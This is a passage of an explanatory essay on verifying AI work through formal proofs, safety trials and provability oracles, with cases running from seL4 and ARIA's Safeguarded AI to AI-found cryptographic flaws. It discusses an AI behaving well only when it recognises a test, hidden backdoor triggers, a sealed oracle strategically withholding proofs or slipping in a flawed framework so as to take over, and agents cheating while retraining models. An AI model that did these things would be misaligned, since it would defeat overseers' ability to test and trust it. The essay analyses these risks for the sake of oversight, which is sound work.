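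Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification, but says that with a world model "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. He thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand more years of microbiology, because biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body is. He also says that neural networks with a few billion parameters are already far too large for verification tools.

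Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces at work in everyday life, and that a proof about a physical system need not simulate it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If $x$ is the weight's distance from its resting point, $v$ its speed, $m$ its mass and $k$ the stiffness of the spring, its energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With an energy of 0.5 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point however long it swings.

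So Dickson goes too far when he says that only a complete simulation would do. But the argument about the spring works because one simple quantity is enough to answer the question, and nobody knows of a similar quantity that distinguishes harmless DNA from harmful DNA. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

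Omohundro also suggested writing engineers' design rules in Lean so anyone could check whether an AI-designed bridge follows them. A critic answered that the rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow them too. The Millennium Bridge supports the critic's point, because it swayed even though its designers meant well. The codes of the time left out the effect of crowds on a moving deck.

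Dickson expects that advances in AI will not improve the models behind such proofs much until it is too late. AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. This makes $\varepsilon$ much easier to reduce, but it does not by itself reduce $\delta$, because a kernel cannot compare a model with the world.

### Proofs about devices and software

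Omohundro defends a narrower proposal for DNA than the one Dickson attacks. A synthesiser would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a governing body, and would erase its own secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would show that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature, but the people who sign would still have to judge whether each sequence is safe.

One of Dickson's readers complained that he had attacked an extreme version of the idea, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The complaint is only partly right, because the same paper describes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro asked for designs that were provably safe for humans. Dickson's argument is strong against these broader proposals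 but has little force against a synthesiser that only has to block known pathogens.

The lock has a drawback when a sequence is new. People can sign with some confidence a sequence that biologists have used for years, but they have no such record for one that an AI system has just invented. They can refuse to sign it, or they can rely on judgement and experiment.

Other proposals of this kind include machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, chips that work only in an approved place or for a limited time, and remote off switches. Dalrymple and colleagues think these may be feasible even if their larger aims are not. Proofs about such devices have two advantages over a proof about a virus. The specification covers only what the device does, not what people later do with its output. Engineers can also build the device to match the model, whereas biologists have to take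 the human body as it is.

The verified software seL4 is an example of such a guarantee in practice. It is the core of an operating system and keeps applications apart from one another. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, announced a proof that seL4 prevents an application from learning information without authorisation on AArch64, a common type of processor. This completed a series of security proofs for that processor, subject to a published list of assumptions. Hardware is usually one of the weak points. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

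### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this line of research with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan was to use AI under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that would verify each output before releasing it.

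Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

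ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects that would have applied the method to physical systems, though the first round continues. At the start of December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The projects' targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

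ARIA cited the pace of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change is not evidence that proofs about physical systems fail. But the most ambitious part of the idea will now get less testing than its supporters planned. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models.

Cybersecurity suits the method because the behaviour of code on a machine is much easier to describe fully than that of a population or an ecosystem. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, leaves out attacks that trick people, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with suppliers or measure the hardware from outside. It estimates that the attacks it covers cause 30–40% of the total cost. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in use. Each team therefore has six weeks to build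 and verify a component, and then a separate team spends a week trying to break it.

### What a series of clean trials shows

The attempts to break a verified component are trials, and trials need no model of everything that might happen. If a plan fails with probability $r$ each time people try it, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when

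$$n \ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 300 trials, this limit is about 1% with no failures and about 1.6% with one failure.

If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car with exactly that rate has more than one chance in three of covering the distance without a failure. After 300 clean trials of a plan, the limit is 1%, which allows 10,000 failures if people then repeat the plan a million times.

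The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. Suppose engineers test a machine 30 times at each of ten sites, and whether it fails depends only on the site. The 300 trials then count as only ten independent ones, so the limit is about 26%. Use can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The earlier safety record would then no longer apply.

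### Harm that trials do not reveal

A trial can count only the failures that appear before it ends. If a harm takes ten years to develop, a million month-long trials will all end without a failure, and the rule will give a limit of three in a million, but only for harms that appear within a month. The only direct remedy is a longer trial. Sometimes people can measure an early sign instead, such as the amount of a gas that stays in the air, but they have to know which sign matters.

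The rule is a poor fit for harm that nobody can undo, because it relies on people learning from failures. People who learn that a drug injures one patient in 50 can stop using it. If the first failure is a disaster for everyone, they learn the failure rate too late, and all earlier records show no failures. They also can't run 300 independent trials of an action that affects the whole planet. To support a claim from experience alone that the risk is at most one in a million per year, they would need about three million years without a disaster.

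Some effects, such as the bridge's swaying and the damage to the ozone layer, depend on scale. Repeated tests of a small version can put an upper bound on the failure rate only for that version. The usual answer is a staged trial, in which people expand use step by step and stop at the first sign of trouble. This works well when harm grows gradually and shows up quickly. But if harm begins suddenly at some threshold, that threshold may lie between the last stage and full use.

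Staging is also slow when harm is delayed. Going from a thousand users to a billion takes six tenfold steps, so if the harm takes ten years to appear, waiting to check for it after each step takes 60 years. Few companies or governments would wait that long while competitors went ahead.

The rule also fails when a system behaves differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests would have given the same clean results, but researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

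Suppose an AI system recognises a share $d$ of its tests and always behaves well in those, while it fails with probability $r$ whenever it believes that the situation is real. Its chance of failing a test is then $(1-d)r$, and $n$ clean tests show only that

$$r \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-d)}.$$

If the system recognises 90% of its tests, 300 clean tests are compatible with a real failure rate of 10%, and if it recognises 99%, they establish nothing. Testers can try to make tests look like ordinary use, but they rarely know $d$. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting guarantees that do not depend on the system's behaviour under test. They add that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and testers who did not know what it was would have almost no chance of finding it.

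### Using proofs and trials together

Monitoring can catch some failures of a world model while a system is running. The hospital robot could measure how fast people move, and slow almost to a stop when anyone exceeds 2 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of check, along with a simpler backup system to take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. A monitor helps only with the assumptions it checks, and only if the warning comes early enough.

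Proof can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose that a car has two sensors, and that it hits an obstacle only if both miss it. To show by direct trial that this happens less than once in a million times, engineers would need about three million clean trials. They could instead test each sensor 3,000 times to show that it misses less than one obstacle in a thousand. If the two sensors' failures are independent, the chance that both miss is below

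$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}.$$

About 6,000 trials and one line of arithmetic replace three million trials, but the result now depends on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If thick fog blinds both sensors on one occasion in 10,000, the real rate is at least a hundred times higher than the calculated limit. There is about a 74% chance that 3,000 ordinary trials would include no such fog, so the engineers would probably have to think of fog themselves and test the two sensors in it together.

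## Where superhuman recombination is safe

The two-sensor calculation fails if the engineers forget to account for fog. To rely less on such assumptions, people could ask an AI system only for answers that are determined by the question, and block all other output.

### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the strictest version of this idea, the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, and Zermelo-Fraenkel (ZF) is the standard version of set theory. He reaches the design through an imagined conversation between Alice, who thinks oracles are safe, and Bob, who doesn't.

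Bob objects that the system may come to want something other than answering questions. Alice responds by adding restrictions. She would put the system in a sealed chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, run it inside three layers of simulation, tell it nothing about its hardware or about people, and let it send only a few bits, at a fixed time. She would then ask it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob still refuses, because a hostile system could give whichever answer suited it and nobody could tell.

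Alice's last version removes that choice. People write down a theorem in advance. The system sends a proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys both the verifier and the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

A hostile system can give either answer to the policy question. But it can make a sound verifier output 1 only if the theorem has a proof, and the system can't affect whether one exists. It can still withhold proofs. If people submit 20 provable theorems, the system can choose any of $2^{20}$ (about a million) subsets to prove, and so influence what they ask next. People can limit this influence by fixing the whole list of questions beforehand and drawing no conclusion from a 0.

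Bob still complains that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob replies that his own field, AI safety research, seldom depends on whether a known statement has a proof. Most of the work is thinking of the right theorems, so the oracle would have advanced the field by perhaps a week or a month.

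Alice then proposes letting the system suggest theorems, which worries Bob more than anything else in the final design. The system could present a framework for building AI, prove a true theorem about it, and hide a flaw in the framework that would later let the system take over. The verifier would accept the proof because it would be valid, and the danger would lie in what the system had chosen to prove.

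### From theorems to designs

A later proposal extends the oracle to problems in *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether any circuit with at most 1,000 components meets a given specification, where the certificate is a circuit that does.

A single bit tells people only that a suitable circuit exists, and they probably want to build it. If the system hands one over, it regains some freedom. When a million circuits meet the specification, its choice among them carries

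$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20 \text{ bits},$$

and the specification does nothing to restrict that choice. The system could pick a circuit that fails in a way the specification doesn't mention.

The remedy is to ask a question with only one right answer, such as which valid design is shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. People can extract this design one bit at a time. They first ask whether any valid design of that length begins with 0. If so, they ask whether one begins with 00, and if not, whether one begins with 10. A design of 10,000 bits takes about 10,000 questions.

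For this to work, people must also be able to trust a "no", which may have no short certificate. The proof about colouring the numbers up to 7,825 certified a "no" and took up 200 terabytes. *Interactive proofs* get around this by letting the verifier ask questions that the system cannot predict.

For example, suppose a system claims that no relabelling of the points in one 50-point network turns it into a second one. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, relabels its points at random, and asks the system which network was picked. If the claim is true, a powerful enough system can always tell. If it is false, the relabelled network gives no information about the verifier's choice, and the system can only guess. However capable the system is and whatever strategy it uses, a false claim survives 20 rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million,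 and 100 rounds with probability of about $10^{-30}$.

Interactive proofs of this kind exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. Nobody knows how much extra work the system would have to do to answer the verifier's questions. The system might also withhold answers strategically, which the proposal describes as a potentially fatal problem.

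The proposal lists some uses as clearly possible, including breaking codes and designing software and hardware to a specification. It lists molecular machines as less certain, because it isn't clear that people could write a mathematical specification for one. Finding the key to an encrypted message is an ideal task for such an oracle, since there is usually one right answer that anyone can check quickly. The system couldn't slip anything extra into the answer, but whoever asked could use the key to read somebody else's messages.

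### Was Bob right that the oracle is useless?

Alice's example has become a test of Bob's verdict. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof that several kernels have accepted and anyone can download. If the result had come from the oracle, mathematicians would have received only a 1.

They would also have had less reason to believe it. The oracle's bit depends on the verifier inside the machine, which could have a bug like the one that let through the Collatz "disproof". Because Alpöge published his proof, strangers could run other checkers on it, and Sernau and his colleagues could rewrite it at a small fraction of its length. Rubinstein expanded his guide to the proof from 164 pages to 265 in a day, adding a fully worked version of the simplest case and a list of the published results that the Lean code uses.

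The larger benefit is still mostly a forecast. Torres reports that the mathematicians Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what the new ideas could make possible in number theory, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling them to take years. Thermite would have prevented that work.

Publishing the proof gives up some of the oracle's protection, because a system can put far more into 17 million lines than into one bit. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against malicious code in the original files by running their checkers only on the exported proof. People who study the proof for ideas face a milder version of Bob's worry, but they can test each idea as they go.

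Bob used "useful" narrowly. He wanted a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't one, so the verdict still holds by his standard. But it is wrong by the ordinary standard, under which a result is useful if people can learn from it or build something with it.

### Checking the question instead of the answer

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes a practical case for checked results. It presents formal proof as a form of *scalable oversight*, a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is beyond what humans can check. The essay began with a discussion in a Stanford laboratory. One colleague worried that models write faster than anyone can read, and another had noticed students who were sure they had found something but could neither explain it nor catch errors in it.

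Miranda's answer is "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." In Alpöge's release, the human has to check about one line in every 850,000, not counting definitions.

The method already has everyday uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may see or change what. A mistake in such rules can expose many people's data, and the rules are hard to test exhaustively. If access depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. Ordinary tests will cover few of these, but a proof can cover them all.

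Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Miranda is still optimistic about the method's reach, and suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Even if that is true, someone would still have to work out the right condition to write, which took a second attempt even for "sort this list".

Miranda and Bob largely agree on this point. Miranda suspects knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human, and Bob thinks choosing the theorem is most of the work. Bob's warning about letting the system choose also applies to current practice. For example, AI wrote the definitions behind the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Whoever writes the definitions partly decides what question the proof answers, so people who rely on the theorem need to read the definitions more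 skeptically than the proof.

### Correct results, harmless uses and safe systems

When an AI system's work passes a sound checker, this supports the conclusion that the result is correct, in the sense of meeting the stated condition. People may also want to conclude that using the result will do no harm or that the system is safe, but the check supports neither conclusion.

Checking that a result is correct doesn't determine how it will be used. It is easy to test whether a decryption key opens a message, but a working key opens it equally well for the owner and for a thief. Results that do more damage can also be easier to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that researchers with a complete attack on a code can hand over the program and let anyone confirm that it recovers the secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to confirm. A Lean proof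 can help, but human experts often still have to judge whether the theorem has been stated properly.

Correctness also says little about the system. Let "pass" mean that a system has submitted a proof and a sound checker has accepted it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}.$$

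Suppose people give a system a 10% chance of being unsafe. If safe and unsafe systems would prove the theorem equally often, the chance is still 10% after the proof passes the check. If unsafe systems are better at mathematics and would prove it twice as often, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9 and the chance rises to about 18%, even though the proof is just as valid.

For example, the agents that retrained small models to correct alignment failures found methods that worked, but they also sometimes cheated. People could reasonably adopt the methods without giving the agents more freedom. The practical risk is that people will come to trust a system after a long run of correct theorems, and then let it do things that no proof kernel can check.

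### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI report that, while testing unreleased models, each company found flaws in some of the codes that keep internet traffic private (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The main worry was how the findings could be used. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods.

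*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes three US agencies, which said on 2 December that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA) warned the same day of "a significant threat" from the discoveries combined with quantum computers. In the same advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

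Both descriptions can be true, because a secret may need to last a long time. Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and needs 3 years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old system must still be private 23 years from now. If someone learns to break that system in 10 years, there is no immediate harm, but an eavesdropper who stores the records now will eventually read them, and no later repair can make them private again. The remedy is to change systems early. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own change to *post-quantum* methods from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cryptographers designed these methods to resist quantum computers, and the new weaknesses don't affect them.

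Anthropic had published other results of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a cut-down version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company released findings about the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum methods, two weeks after showing them to several outside cryptographers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), these experts judge that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far out of reach, and they recommend continuing the move to post-quantum methods. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) likewise says that the formal correctness of the Lean proofs released with the findings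 doesn't show that anyone can carry out the attack. The withheld findings threatened systems in use and the published ones did not, so mathematical correctness wasn't what decided which findings became public.

Governments and researchers disagree about what to do next. According to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering security clearances for such work and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions. One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

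Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who helped invent interactive proofs, wants researchers to be cautious about disclosure but not to slow their work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people gain confidence in a code when it survives determined attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a business interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her second point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third could as well. A pause would leave the weaknesses in place while delaying the people most likely to report them. Publishing the methods immediately would help attackers before hospitals and banks had time to change their systems.

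Withholding the methods also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the official statements name no algorithms and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet, which leaves everyone else to work from hints. Like Alice, the public has little more than one bit of information, but it has no verifier to inspect. If the weakness is practical to exploit, outsiders could publish an encrypted message and see whether the companies can read it. Success would confirm the claim without revealing the method. This test would not work for a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but not enough to make the attack practical.

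### Four questions about a checked result

Someone deciding whether to use a result that passed a check can ask four questions. The table applies them to five kinds of composite.

| Composite | Does the formal condition capture what people want? | Is the checker sound, however hard a system searches? | Does use stay within what was checked? | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Yes, once experts have read the statement and definitions | Very nearly, with several independent kernels | Yes in other proofs, no if it helps break a code | Usually, but nobody can unpublish a method |
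| Sorting program | Yes for the output, often not for speed or leaks | Very nearly, for the part with a proof | Only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes | Usually, with a new version, but not leaked data |
| Aircraft part | Yes for the shape, partly for strength | No, because simulations have flaws | Only under the expected loads, wear and repairs | Yes before the part flies, not after a crash |
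| Drug | Partly, since a laboratory measure is not health | No | Often not, because patients and doses vary | People can stop taking it, but some injuries last |
| Economic policy | Rarely, because people disagree about the aim | No | Rarely, because people change their behaviour | Slowly and at a cost |

A good answer in one column can make up for a poor one in another. A company that can withdraw a bad page layout within a minute can let an AI system try thousands of layouts with only a rough check. If people can't undo a mistake, the other three answers matter much more.

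**The sorting program** can still fail when it is used under conditions its proof doesn't cover. A common sorting method repeatedly splits a list at the midpoint between two positions, $(\text{low} + \text{high})/2$. This formula is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but many computers store positions in a form that cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum can pass that limit and become negative, and the program fails. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that a search routine in Java's standard library, which used the same formula, had contained this error for about nine years. A proof about the machine's own numbers would have exposed the error, so the remedy is to prove programs correct for those numbers instead of ordinary whole numbers.

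**The aircraft part** can be tested reliably, but the part tested may differ from the ones that fly. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight, and 56 people died. De Havilland had put a cabin section through more than 15,000 pressure cycles, yet each aircraft failed after fewer than 1,300 flights. Engineers had earlier overloaded the test section, which made the metal around its openings more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet, so the test overstated how long the fleet would last.

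An AI system that searches millions of shapes for the lightest one that passes a simulation will tend to remove metal wherever the simulation underestimates the stress, so the chosen shape may be too weak. Engineers can still use such a system if they use the simulation only to choose candidates and then load real parts until they break.

**The drug** has to meet a condition that is easy to state but may be the wrong one. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart disease by improving patients' cholesterol. In a trial of about 15,000 people, it raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. But 93 of the patients who took it died, compared with 59 in the comparison group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. An AI system searching for molecules that improve cholesterol would have ranked torcetrapib highly, and correctly so by that measure.

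Trials on people come closer to what matters, but a large supply of candidates weakens them too. A typical trial has about a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. If an AI system proposed 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would pass one trial. If each had to pass two independent trials, the expected number would fall to

$$1{,}000 \times 0.025^2 \approx 0.6.$$

Regulators have often asked for two trials, which works reasonably well while companies test drugs in small numbers. If companies tested a million useless candidates, about 625 would pass both trials by chance. The cost of trials and the number of willing patients would limit the search long before it reached a million candidates. A superhuman drug designer would therefore still have to wait for slow human trials, except where biologists had found an early measure that reliably predicts health.

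**The economic policy** does badly on every question. From 1696 England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough measure of the owner's wealth. Anyone could check the revenue arithmetic, which required only the tax rates and the number of windows. But people bricked up windows to avoid the tax, which cost the government money and left families with less light and air. Parliament did not abolish the tax until 1851. A proof about the revenue from the existing windows would have been valid but of little use, because the tax changed the number of windows.

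Even so, a policy can contain parts that a kernel could check. One example is a system of taxes and benefits that should never leave a family worse off for earning more. If $n(x)$ is what a family keeps when it earns $x$, the condition is

$$n(y) \geq n(x) \quad \text{whenever } y > x.$$

Real systems sometimes break this rule where one benefit ends just as a tax begins. An AI system could search an enormous number of combinations of rates and thresholds for one that satisfies the rule at a given cost, assuming earnings don't change. People could accept its proof without knowing how it found the answer. The proof would not show how many people would take better-paid work as a result, so the government would still need to try the new rates and thresholds in one region first.
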